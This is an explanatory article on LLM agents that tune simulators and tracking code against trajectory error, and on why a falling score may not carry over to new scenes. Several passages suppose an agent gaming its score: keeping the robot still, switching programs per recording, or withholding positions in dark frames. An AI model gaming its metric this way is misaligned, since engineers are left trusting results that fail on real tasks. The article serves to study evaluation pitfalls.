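# Tuning LLM agents on trajectory error: does improvement on a fixed test carry over to new scenes?

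## What does it mean for an agent to correct itself against trajectory error?

In a large language model (LLM) agent, the model repeatedly writes a program, receives the result as text from the software that runs it, and acts on that result. Engineers use such agents to fit simulators to filmed objects, to improve the software with which a robot estimates its own position, and to write programs that predict where pedestrians will walk. Each of these tasks produces a path through space, and trajectory error measures the distance between that path and a recorded one. The agent proposes a change, runs it, reads the error and proposes another change, in a cycle called the refinement loop. The loop often uses only a handful of recordings. A falling error on those recordings does not by itself show whether the result will also do well on others.

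### One round of the loop

An invented example shows how this works and can be checked by hand. A camera films a wooden block that leaves a pusher at 1 metre per second and slides 25 cm across a table before it stops. The agent has a simulator with the same block, table and push, but it does not know the coefficient of friction (the ratio of the friction force to the force that presses the block onto the table). It guesses 0.4. A block with starting speed $v$ and friction $\mu$ stops after a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so the simulated block stops after about 13 cm. A script compares the simulated and filmed positions at matched times and returns an error. The program and its error go into the prompt (the text the model works from), and the model proposes a lower value. At 0.2, the simulated block stops after 25.5 cm and the error is almost zero.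 Each value the loop tries is called a candidate, and the error returned for it is its score.

In *LLMPhy*, Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues (2024) built a loop very close to this one. In each round, an LLM writes a program that sets the physical parameters, a physics simulator runs it, and a script computes the squared distance between the simulated and recorded paths. If the error is above a threshold, the script adds the program and the error to the prompt for the next round. The researchers allowed up to 30 rounds and kept the parameters with the lowest error. In their tests on real objects, a robot pushed a tray of boxes at 0.1 to 0.4 metres per second in front of a single camera, and the agent estimated each object's mass, friction, damping, inertia and stiffness. The program gives these variables their physical names, so the model can draw on textbook physics, whereas a conventional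 optimiser has only the numbers. For instance, the model can lower friction when an object slides instead of falling over.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vid2Sid*, describe a round on real hardware. They gave a vision-language model (one that takes images or video as well as text) paired clips of a robotic finger and its simulation. The model judged the simulated finger too slow and too heavily damped, and it cut friction from 143 to 25 and damping from 190 to 30. The mean distance between the simulated and the real fingertip fell from 50.1 to 20.7 pixels in that one step. Later corrections were smaller and less reliable, which is why the procedure returns the best candidate of its ten rounds and not the last. (Picking the lowest of many scores has a cost of its own, selection bias.)

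Qiu and colleagues found that removing the record of earlier attempts from the model's prompt reduced the error on new motions by 10% for the finger and by roughly 40% for a soft robotic tentacle. They suspect that the history keeps the model close to its early guesses. This is weak evidence, since they had only three training runs per setting, but it suggests that feeding everything back to the model is optional.

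The loop can also start from a failure. In *CoRAL* (2026), when a robot pushes an object and the object barely moves, the LLM receives the current mass and friction values and the recent history, and returns corrected values. A candidate can also be a program instead of a list of parameters. The search in *Praxist* (2026) changed the code of FAST-LIVO2, which combines laser, camera and motion-sensor readings to track the position of a moving platform. It scored each version by the error of the tracked path, which averaged 0.0937 m for the baseline program.

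### What the score changes

Both Cherian and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues kept their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fixed. Only the simulator's parameters and the prompt changed. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026) applies the same restriction to an ongoing physical process. The agent has to adapt from live feedback without retraining, even though the feedback is noisy and partial and a trial can use up time and materials.

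Reinforcement learning changes an agent's weights so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. *Online Adaptation of Visual Odometry Frontends with Image-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a robotics problem, estimating a camera's motion from its images. Visual odometry, as this is called, depends on settings that engineers usually tune on old recordings and then freeze. Here, a policy trained beforehand chooses the settings anew as images from a new recording arrive.

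In a loop with fixed weights, the score still acts as a reward because it determines which candidate survives. But it affects only the candidate and the prompt, so a new session with an empty prompt starts with the same model as before. Most of the evidence on LLM agents and trajectory error comes from loops of this sort. Findings about reinforcement learning apply to these loops only where the argument depends on selection by score and not on training the weights.

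### Three numbers for the same path

Write $p_t$ for the recorded position at time step $t$, $\hat p_t$ for the position that the program produces, and $n$ for the number of steps. Work on predicting the movement of pedestrians and vehicles mostly uses two measures, which *A Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (2026) sets out in their usual form. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one:

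$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_n-p_n\rVert .$$

Robots and cameras that track their own motion need something else, because the estimated path may start from an arbitrary origin and heading. For these, Sturm, Engelhard and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for the Evaluation of RGB-D SLAM Systems*, defined the absolute trajectory error (ATE). (SLAM, simultaneous localisation and mapping, is the task of recovering a camera's path and a map of its surroundings together.) An algorithm first finds the rotation $R$ and shift $b$ that lay the estimated path as closely as possible over the true one. The ATE is the root mean square (RMSE) of the distances that remain:

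$$\mathrm{ATE}=\min_{R,\,b}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert R\hat p_t+b-p_t\rVert^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Suppose that a path has four points, with errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 m, and that no rotation or shift would improve the fit. The squares add up to 0.22, a quarter of that is 0.055, and the root is about 0.235 m. The mean is 0.2 m and the final error 0.4 m. The last point supplies half of the plain sum but nearly three quarters of the squared sum, so a single bad stretch weighs more in the ATE than in the ADE. This can change which candidate wins. Compare a second candidate that is off by 0.22 m at every point:

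| Candidate | Errors at the four points (m) | RMSE | Mean (ADE) | Final (FDE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.235 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.220 |

A loop keeps A if it scores by ADE and B if it scores by ATE or FDE. Some loops combine measures. *TrajEvo* (2025), in which an LLM evolves programs that predict how people will move, scores each program by 0.6 times its ADE plus 0.4 times its FDE, each for the best of 20 predictions.

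The same name can also cover different calculations. *ReCoG* (2020) complains that many papers report ADE and FDE without an equation, so readers cannot tell whether the squared error was rooted. For candidate A, the mean of the squared distances is 0.055, while the mean distance is 0.2. Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, give both the root mean square and the plain mean as standard summaries of the error after alignment. The script in TUM Computer Vision Group's *Useful tools for the RGB-D benchmark* prints only the root mean square by default.

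Papers differ in how they align the two paths before computing the ATE. *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?* (2022) treats a change of scale as optional. *Map2SLAM* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits scale, which lets a path of the right shape but the wrong size score well. For the sliding block, even a shift would be a poor idea, because a simulated block that runs parallel to the filmed one, 10 cm to the side, has an ADE of 0.1 m but an ATE of zero.

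### Tuning scenes and held-out scenes

A scene is one recording, environment or condition on which the loop produces and scores a path. Tuning scenes are those whose scores the agent receives while it works. Held-out scenes play no part in the loop, and the experimenter scores them only after it ends. If $E(c,s)$ is the error of the final candidate $c$ on scene $s$, then the transfer gap is the average error on the held-out scenes $H$ minus the average error on the tuning scenes $T$:

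$$\text{transfer gap}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{s\in H}E(c,s)-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s\in T}E(c,s).$$

The gap is most informative alongside the untuned starting point's error on the same held-out scenes, because the gap alone can mislead. With friction at 0.2, the simulated block overshoots the filmed one by half a centimetre at 1 metre per second. At 2 metres per second every sliding distance is four times as long, so the same small error in the friction value gives an overshoot of about 2 cm. The gap is positive because the block slides farther in the new scene, even though the candidate is no worse. A useless candidate can also have a gap of zero if it is equally wrong in every scene.

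Held-out scenes must play no part in the correction, including the choice of which changes to keep. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), an agent adjusted a simulator, including its friction, to match films of small robots on obstacle courses. The researchers split the films into a training set and a validation set, and a change stayed only if it also held on the validation runs. The adjusted simulator correctly predicted 9 of the 10 validation outcomes, but those runs had influenced which changes stayed, so they don't count as held-out scenes. Robots that agents designed afterwards provided a cleaner test. Of those that passed in simulation, 66% crossed the real course. For the 22 initial designs, whose films the agent had used for fitting, the simulator had correctly predicted 20 outcomes. The difference between that success rate and the 66% is not a transfer gap, because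 the 66% covers only predicted passes, while the other figure also includes predicted failures.

Sturm and colleagues had protected their benchmark more simply. They published the training sequences in full but scored results on the testing sequences only through the benchmark's website, "to avoid over-fitting".

Held-out scenes also differ in how far they lie from the tuning scenes. A new scene can count as the same kind if it could have turned up among the tuning scenes had someone kept recording in the same way. Another push of the same block on the same table meets this criterion, but a push on carpet or a collision with a second block does not. The formula for the stopping distance does not contain the mass, so the agent could enter almost any mass without changing its score, and the mistake would show only when the block hit something. Cherian and colleagues had a related problem with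 their real boxes, where many combinations of parameters give indistinguishable paths. They therefore tested parameters from one film on the same objects at other push speeds instead of grading the parameters themselves.

The line between new scenes of the same kind and scenes of a different kind is not always sharp. Qiu and colleagues tuned the tentacle at one frequency of movement, then tested it on motions that varied in both strength and frequency. The tentacle and simulator were the same, but more recording at the old frequency could not have produced those scenes. A second paper on the pedestrian programs, also titled *TrajEvo* (2025), makes the larger claim that they do well on data from outside the distribution they evolved on. Success on scenes of the same kind would not be enough to support that claim.

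### Two ways for a falling error to mislead

Suppose the filmed strip of table is smoother than the rest. Friction of 0.2 suits the strip, but elsewhere the true value is nearer 0.25, and there the real block stops after 20 cm while the simulated one slides 25.5 cm. This is overfitting, an improvement on the tuning scenes that does not appear on held-out scenes. Filming more pushes on other parts of the table moves the best single value towards one that suits the whole table, which shrinks the transfer gap. The gap shrinks more slowly when the candidates are programs, because a program can include a special rule for each scene.

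Now suppose the block also turns as it slides, and the engineer needs its final orientation because a gripper has to pick it up. The score measures only the position of the block's centre. A candidate with the right friction but the wrong resistance to turning will put the centre in the right place and leave the block at the wrong angle. Scoring a thousand more films the same way would not correct this, and the transfer gap could be zero throughout. The error comes from the proxy, which is the measurable quantity the loop optimises in place of what the engineer wants.

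Adding tuning scenes of the same kind helps distinguish overfitting from a mismatch between trajectory error and the purpose. As the number of scenes grows, each candidate's average score approaches its true average over all such scenes, and overfitting fades. The loop then settles on whatever minimises trajectory error. If that differs from what serves the purpose, the difference will remain even with unlimited scenes, and only measuring the purpose directly (here, the angle of the block) will reveal it.

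Held-out scenes do catch some faulty proxies. In Qiu and colleagues' loop, the model could also choose how strongly the motors moved in the next recording, and a robot that hardly moves produces a small pixel error whatever its friction. They set a minimum strength of movement and ran the held-out tests with fixed motor commands. This works because the agent can no longer reduce the error by keeping the robot still, but it would not help with the block's angle.

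An error that persists as scenes are added may also come from the simulator. When Qiu and colleagues put the tentacle under water, all six methods they compared ended with errors between 71.7 and 80.7 pixels on new motions, which they attribute to a drag model too simple for the real flow. More films would not have fixed the drag model either. But this kind of limit is visible because the trajectory error stays high, whereas a faulty proxy can leave the trajectory error low on every scene while the block still lies at the wrong angle.

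## Why can a falling error fail to carry over to another scene?

A loop can lower the error on its tuning scenes without finding anything that works elsewhere, even when the score measures exactly what the engineer wants. The winning candidate may have been lucky on those scenes, or the scenes may contain too little information to tell a right candidate from a wrong one. Recording more scenes of the same kind reduces the first problem but not the second.

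### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a program that tracks a robot's position, and all 20 have the same average error of 0.10 m across all scenes. On the few scenes used for tuning, each version does slightly better or worse than that by luck, perhaps because one recording has a sharp turn that suits it. Assume these differences are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.01 m. The lowest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the best version appears to have an error of about 0.081 m. The engineer sees a 19% improvement, but the error on new scenes still averages 0.10 m, because choosing the version with the lowest error also selects for luck on the tuning scenes, an effect called selection bias.

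The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best version would appear to have an error of 0.088 m with 5 candidates, 0.078 m with 50 and 0.068 m with 1,000. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) describes the same pattern in statistical model selection. The bias is negligible when there are few models to choose from, and it is likely to grow as the pool gets larger and as each choice builds on the one before. Choices usually build on each other in refinement loops, because the agent edits the best candidate so far.

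The example is too pessimistic about real loops, for two reasons. First, variants of one program tend to fail in the same places, so they share some of their luck. A difficult scene that raises every candidate's error favours none of them, and only the differences in luck matter. If the luck of any two versions had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would halve and the best version would appear to have an error of 0.091 m. Second, candidates differ in quality. Suppose their true errors have a mean of 0.10 m and a standard deviation of 0.01 m, the same as that of the luck. The lowest of 20 scores is then about 0.074 m, and the candidate that earned it has a true error of about 0.087 m on average, so half of the apparent gain is real. The loop was right to keep that candidate, since the scores give no better basis for choosing, but it would be a mistake to report 0.074 m as its error.

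Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and study it in searches over prompts and LLM programs. They separate the question of which candidate looked best on the sample used in the search from the question of how well the output of the whole search procedure would do on new data. A single number tends to blur the two, but the lowest score does not measure the second.

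Running every candidate several times and averaging the results helps when the program itself is erratic, as tracking software that uses random numbers can be. Repeated runs can neither measure nor reduce the uncertainty that comes from having drawn one set of questions instead of another, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats separately and calls data noise. In the paper's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The second model is not reliably better, even if each model gives the same answers on every run.

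If the tracking example has run-to-run noise of 0.01 m as well as luck in which scenes were chosen, the best-scoring of the 20 equally good versions appears to have an error of 0.074 m after one run each. With 100 runs each, the figure rises to 0.081 m. More runs won't raise it further, and only new scenes can bring it back to 0.10 m.

### How many scenes would be enough

The normal distribution was a convenience, and a more cautious calculation works without it. Scale the errors so that they lie between 0 and 1, for instance by measuring in metres and counting anything above 1 m as 1. For a candidate $c$, let $\hat E(c)$ be its average error on $n$ tuning scenes and $E(c)$ its average over all scenes of that kind. If the scenes are independent draws and someone chose $c$ before seeing any scores, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives

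$$P\left(|\hat E(c)-E(c)|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Now take $k$ candidates, all chosen beforehand. The probability that at least one of their scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed the sum of the $k$ separate probabilities, which is $2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

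With probability at least 95%, all $k$ scores then lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true errors, including the score of whichever candidate wins.

For 50 candidates, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.03 with 5,000 scenes but 0.52 with 14, so a measured error of 0.10 m on 14 scenes would be compatible with a true error of 0.62 m. The number of candidates contributes only a small part of this, since even a single candidate tested on 14 scenes has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.36. The number of candidates, $k$, affects $\varepsilon$ only through a logarithm, while the number of scenes enters through a square root, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many scenes.

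Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most erratic errors possible, but most programs are less erratic. If the average over 14 scenes varies by 0.01 m, as in the tracking example, a normal distribution would put all 50 scores within about 0.033 m of their true values. But an engineer would have to estimate that variation from the same 14 scenes, which may not include the worst cases. If a program loses its position completely in one scene out of 20, there is a 49% chance that this failure appears in none of the 14 scenes. Unlike the narrower interval, Hoeffding's interval of 0.52 covers such failures.

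### Thousands of frames from one recording

A short drive can produce 5,000 camera frames, each with its own position error, but these errors are not independent, so it would be a mistake to enter $n=5{,}000$ in the formula. The frames all come from one room, with one floor, one camera calibration and one kind of light, so a setting that happens to suit that room suits nearly all of them. The errors are also linked in time, since a misjudged turn displaces every later position.

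A standard formula for grouped data shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of $n$ recordings supplies $m$ frames, and that the errors of two frames from the same recording have correlation $\rho$. Their overall average is then as reliable as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. With a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 frames of a single drive are worth about two. Fourteen recordings of 1,000 frames each are worth 28, and making the recordings longer would hardly change this, whereas filming another 14 would double it. The 0.5 is an invented figure. An engineer with only one recording could not estimate the correlation at all, because that takes a comparison between recordings.

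For this reason, results from image classification don't carry over directly to trajectory error. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let research agents tune image classifiers against a validation set of 5,000 pictures, which amount to nearly 5,000 independent samples. A loop that tracks a robot through 14 recordings has a sample size $n$ of 14.

### When each candidate depends on the last score

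The union bound also requires choosing all the candidates before scoring any of them. Refinement loops break this condition because the model reads the first score before it writes the second candidate. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways an agent that reuses its benchmark can accept a false improvement: picking the best of several candidates in a round, testing over many rounds, and fitting later candidates to earlier results. A union bound over the tests accounts for the first two, which would occur even with new scenes in every round, but the third needs a different count.

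Suppose the loop returns only one bit after each test, indicating whether the candidate improved on the best so far, and everything else is fixed, including the random numbers the LLM uses. There is then one possible first candidate. The second depends on one answer, so it has two possibilities, and the third has four. After 50 answers there can be up to $2^{50}$ histories, about a million billion, and each may lead to a different final candidate. The loop follows only one history, but the scenes determine which one, so a guarantee has to hold for every candidate the loop might have reached.

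Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved a general version of this argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), extending the theory they began in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). If the earlier answers fit into $b$ bits, and the next result would fail to generalise with probability at most $\beta$ for any fixed set of answers, then in the adaptive process it fails with probability at most $2^b\beta$. Each added bit of feedback doubles this bound, so a long record of precise scores weakens the guarantee far more than a few bits do.

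A score with four decimals, like the 0.0937 m from which the *Praxist* search started, has about 10,000 possible values, so 50 such scores allow $10{,}000^{50}$ histories. Entering the number of possible final candidates for $k$ in the formula gives these values of $\varepsilon$:

| Feedback before the final choice | 14 scenes | 100 scenes | 5,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 1 candidate chosen beforehand | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
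| None, 50 candidates chosen beforehand | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 50 one-bit answers | above 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 50 scores with four decimals | above 1 | above 1 | 0.22 |

A value above 1 guarantees nothing, because the errors lie between 0 and 1. Many loops return more than a score. For example, Qiu and colleagues gave their model paired video clips of the real and simulated robot.

Limiting the number of possible histories narrows the interval again. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 one-bit answers but stopped the agent after seven improvements. That leaves about 14 million possible histories at the last improvement and gives an interval of ±4.7 percentage points for 5,000 examples.

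We can also count the possible results instead of the histories. If an agent sets five simulator parameters for an object, each to one of 100 values fixed in advance, it can only end at one of $10^{10}$ settings, however many rounds it runs. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 for 5,000 scenes, but 0.98 for 14. For a program of 200 tokens (the word fragments that an LLM writes), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, $\varepsilon$ is 0.48 even with 5,000 scenes. This count is far too pessimistic because most strings of tokens are not sensible programs, but it shows why an agent that edits code has more room to overfit than one that adjusts a few numbers.

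### An attack that learns nothing but the test

A guarantee can be weak without anything going wrong in practice. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that adaptive feedback can do real damage, using a machine learning competition as their setting. Entrants submit a yes-or-no label for each test item and see what share they got wrong. An entrant who knows nothing about the items can proceed as follows:

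1. Submit $k$ sets of completely random labels.
2. Read the score of each set.
3. Keep the sets that got at least half the labels right.
4. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept sets give.

With 400 random sets and 4,000 scored items, a set gets half of the items right, give or take 0.8 percentage points. About 200 sets score above half, and they average 50.6%. Their small advantage is spread over all the items, so combining these 200 sets by majority vote gets about 57% of the scored items right, while the best single set among the 400 would reach only about 52.3%. On any other items, the vote and the individual sets all remain at 50%.

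The advantage from voting grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas the advantage from picking the best single set grows only as $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) restates the voting result in terms of expected error. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. With scores rounded to five decimals, as in Kaggle competitions, the public score improved steadily with more submissions, but the final entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin.

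An LLM agent can combine lucky results in a similar way, though it has no reason to submit random guesses. Suppose it sees the errors of the 20 equally good tracking programs from earlier on each of 14 scenes separately. If the average over 14 scenes varies by 0.01 m, the error on a single scene varies by about 0.037 m. The agent could write a program that recognises each recording and switches to the tracking program that did best on it. The switching program's error would be about 0.03 m on the tuning scenes, compared with 0.081 m for the luckiest single program, but 0.10 m on a new scene. The loop tested only 20 candidates before the agent wrote the switching program, which is one of $20^{14}$ possible combinations.

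A careful analyst can make the same mistake unintentionally. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 attributes that are pure noise. The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data and keeps only those whose correlation in the holdout data has the same sign and is strong enough. A classifier built from the 500 strongest scores over 63% on both sets, although no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. The holdout data were no longer an independent test because the analyst had used them to choose the attributes. The researchers add that cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have solved the problem, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

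Ordinary research seems to stay far from these extremes. Bertran and colleagues point to studies of heavily reused benchmarks in which most improvements held up on new test data. They suggest that successful strategies can be described in a few words. In their experiments, one agent tuned a model against validation scores, and a second agent largely reproduced that model's performance using only a 32-token prompt and the training data. A prompt that short cannot carry much information about the quirks of a validation set. Sun and colleagues found that keeping the best of up to eight proposals per round for 200 rounds overstated the final gain by 0.43 percentage points, while the real gain was about 7 points. Nearly a fifth of the accepted changes, however, brought no real improvement.

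Neither result gives much reason to trust a test on 14 recordings, because Sun and colleagues had 2,000 independent examples in that comparison and Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 in their image and text classification tasks. The argument from short descriptions still applies to trajectory error. It favours candidates that can be summed up in a sentence, such as "lower the friction to 0.2", over long programs with many special cases.

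### Different parameters, the same path

In a case without luck, the camera is perfect, every push has the same result, and the agent has unlimited films. A block leaves the pusher at 2 metres per second and stops after 1 metre, and the loop scores the simulator by the block's final position.

Constant friction explains this if it slows the block by 2 m/s every second, since the stopping distance is $v^2/(2a)=4/4=1$ m. Damping that is proportional to speed, as in a thick fluid, explains it just as well. With a damping rate $c$ of 2 per second, the block travels $v/c=2/2=1$ m. Mixtures of the two also fit. The predictions separate when the block starts at 4 m/s:

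| Candidate | Constant deceleration (m/s²) | Damping (per second) | Distance from 2 m/s | Distance from 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction only | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 m | 4.00 m |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 m | 2.57 m |
| Damping only | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 m | 2.00 m |

A parameter is identifiable from a set of recordings if only one value of it fits them. Here neither the friction nor the damping is identifiable. A thousand more films at 2 m/s would not help, and held-out films at 2 m/s would give a transfer gap of zero for all three candidates. One film at 4 m/s would be enough to tell the candidates apart. The remedy is therefore to add different scenes, rather than just more scenes as for selection bias.

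Part of the ambiguity comes from the score. After $t$ seconds, the block with friction has travelled $2t-t^2$ metres (until it stops at one second) and the block with damping has travelled $1-e^{-2t}$ metres. They end at the same place but are up to 16 cm apart on the way, at about 0.8 seconds. A loop could therefore distinguish pure friction from pure damping if it scored every frame and its tracking error was well below 16 cm, but not if it scored only the final displacement.

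Other ambiguities remain even when a perfect film is scored frame by frame. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recover gravity, friction and speed from AI-generated videos to check whether the motion follows the values in the prompt. They note that an object sliding on a level surface decelerates at $\mu g$, so its motion gives only the product of friction and gravity. A deceleration of 2 m/s² fits a friction coefficient of 0.20 under the Earth's gravity and one of 1.23 under the Moon's. Both settings correctly predict every slide on that surface, at any speed. But if the block slides off an 80 cm table, the Earth setting predicts a fall of 0.40 seconds and the Moon setting predicts 0.99 seconds.

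Li and colleagues also warn that a sharp minimum in the error, often taken as reassurance, shows only that a parameter is well determined given the values assumed for the others. If an engineer fixes gravity and varies the friction, the error has a sharp minimum at one friction value. Fixing gravity at another value would give an equally sharp minimum at a different friction. Gravity is known on a real table, but few people know the mass, stiffness and damping of a box in advance, and an agent may have to estimate all three together.

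*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns videos into simulations by fitting starting speeds, friction, bounciness and masses to the tracked motion, but that motion does not fully determine the masses. Stopping distance does not depend on mass, and a collision reveals only the ratio of the two masses. Suppose a 1 kg object moving at 3 m/s strikes a 2 kg object at rest, and they separate at half the speed at which they met. The first object stops and the second moves off at 1.5 m/s. Objects of 10 kg and 20 kg would move in exactly the same way, because the force between them would be ten times as strong and each would be ten times as hard to accelerate.

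Yang and colleagues handle this by assigning a reference mass to one object in each group of objects that touch. If two groups never touch, the film contains no information about their relative masses. To predict a new collision between them, the system has to rely on the objects' appearance and on values fitted for similar objects. The prediction may be accurate, but the low error on the original film is not evidence that it is.

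The same reasoning applies to the textbook physics that gives an LLM its advantage over a conventional optimiser. An LLM asked about a wooden block on a table will probably choose dry friction over fluid damping, and it will probably be right. That choice comes from the model's prior knowledge, since both options gave the same error at 2 m/s. If the block has an oiled base, the same prior knowledge could lead the model to choose dry friction wrongly, with an equally low error.

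How much variety the recordings need depends on the motion. *Physics from Video* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives requirements for systems that behave like a damped spring. If the system swings back and forth as it settles, one clip covering at least two full swings is enough to recover both the damping and the stiffness, because the system passes through the same positions several times at different speeds. If it returns to rest without swinging, the method needs three different trajectories. These numbers apply to a harder task than most loops face, in which a neural network has to learn from raw pixels what counts as the position. A loop that starts from tracked positions may need fewer clips, but for the sliding block too, passing through each position once at one speed reveals little about the forces.

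### A wrong simulator with a good fit

In Qiu and colleagues' underwater test the error stayed high, but a wrong simulator can also fit well if one of its parameters makes up for what is missing. Suppose the real block slows down through damping alone, at 2 per second, and the simulator contains only constant friction. At a launch speed of 2 m/s, the real block stops after 1 m. If the agent sets the friction coefficient to 0.20, the simulated block also stops after 1 m and the error in final position is zero, even though this coefficient is not a property of the table. At 4 m/s, the simulated block slides 4 m and the real one 2 m.

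*PHAST* (2026) reports the same effect in models that learn the motion of pendulums and similar systems from data. When both the masses and the energy function that produces the forces were free to vary, the fitted parameters were wrong despite a low trajectory error. Fixing the energy function, or at least its general form, made it possible to recover the masses accurately. According to the paper, the modeled energy loss can also absorb errors from elsewhere in the model, much as the block's friction absorbed the missing damping. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in methods that compare rendered video with real video pixel by pixel, where a flexible enough renderer can compensate for incorrect physics by adjusting the appearance of the scene.

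Measurement errors can end up in a parameter too. *IRIS* (2026), a benchmark for recovering physical parameters from real videos, fits its reference values for damping and friction to tracked motion, and acknowledges that they "carry the error of the tracker and the fit model". For a cone sliding down a slope, it computes the friction coefficient from the cone's acceleration and the slope's angle. On a 20-degree slope, a one-degree error in the measured angle would shift the coefficient by about 0.02. An agent whose value matches the reference may have reproduced the measurement error.

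Fitting each scene separately can expose this kind of fault. In the example with damping, the best friction coefficient is 0.20 for the 2 m/s push and 0.41 for the 4 m/s push. A real coefficient of dry friction would not double with speed, so the change suggests the simulator lacks a force. An agent that fits one value to both films would choose a value in between and get a moderate error on each, which is easier to mistake for noise.

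## What can a low trajectory error leave out?

Trajectory error often measures something narrower than what the engineer wants. It depends on how the script aligns the two paths, which positions it counts and how it averages the errors, and each choice can hide a fault. An agent that sees only the score gets no signal to avoid these faults, and exploiting one may be the easiest way to lower the score. Even a carefully computed error may have little to do with whether a vehicle can drive the path.

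### Faults that alignment removes

Suppose a camera travels 100 m along a winding corridor, and a program estimates a path of the same shape that is 200 m long. If the alignment fits scale as well as rotation and shift, it halves the estimated path, and the absolute trajectory error (ATE) is zero. A robot that relied on the original estimate to stop 10 m ahead would stop after 5 m. Researchers who compare single-camera systems often look only at the shape of the path, because a large, distant scene and a small, near one can produce the same images in a moving camera. Fitting scale is suitable when size doesn't matter or another sensor supplies it.

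Rotating and shifting the estimated path to fit the true one can also hide errors. Suppose a robot drives 100 m in a straight line, and its heading estimate jumps by 2 degrees halfway along. If the two paths are aligned only at the start, the estimated end point is 1.75 m to the side and the root mean square error is 0.71 m. Fitting the whole path tilts the estimate, which spreads the error over both halves and lowers the ATE to 0.25 m. The robot could not have made this correction while driving, because the fit uses true positions it had not yet reached.

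Rønning and colleagues call whole-track alignment the most generous choice and alignment on the first pose (position and orientation) the least. They also point out that a system with a motion sensor can measure the direction of gravity, so it should get tilt right, but aligning its path with an unrestricted rotation corrects any tilt error without penalty. They propose declaring, for each system, which parts of its position and orientation it cannot determine, so that the script corrects only those.

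### Missing positions, averages and lucky guesses

The ATE averages over the positions that a program reports. Suppose 100 of a recording's 1,000 frames show a dark corridor. A program that reports a position for every frame, with an error of 0.05 m in the light and 1 m in the dark, has an ATE of 0.32 m. An agent could lower this to 0.05 m by adding a rule that withholds the position whenever the image is dark, but the robot would then have no position in the corridor.

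Gao and colleagues took precautions against this when they evaluated Map2SLAM. They did not report results for methods that often lost track, and they listed but did not rank a system that gives positions only for selected frames. The ATE formula does not penalise missing frames, so people had to make these decisions. An unattended tuning loop needs an added penalty, such as a fixed large error for every missing position.

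Averaging across scenes can also hide a large error in one of them. Suppose candidate A has an error of 10 cm in each of 20 scenes, while candidate B has 5 cm in 19 scenes and 1 m in the last. B's mean is 9.75 cm, so the loop keeps B, even if a 1 m error means hitting a wall. Medians hide even more. Rønning and colleagues ran four tracking programs on 55 recordings chosen to be difficult, such as those from tunnels with few landmarks. The best program had a median error of 0.77 m across recordings, but each program, including that one, had an average error of at least 5 m in 21 or more of the recordings.

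Programs that predict where people or vehicles will go often make several guesses, and the script counts only the closest. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from the self-driving company Waymo, defines this measure as

$$\mathrm{minADE}=\min_{k}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert \hat p^{\,k}_t-p_t\rVert ,$$

where $\hat p^{\,k}_t$ is the position in the $k$-th guess. The pedestrian programs in *TrajEvo* get the best of 20 guesses in this way.

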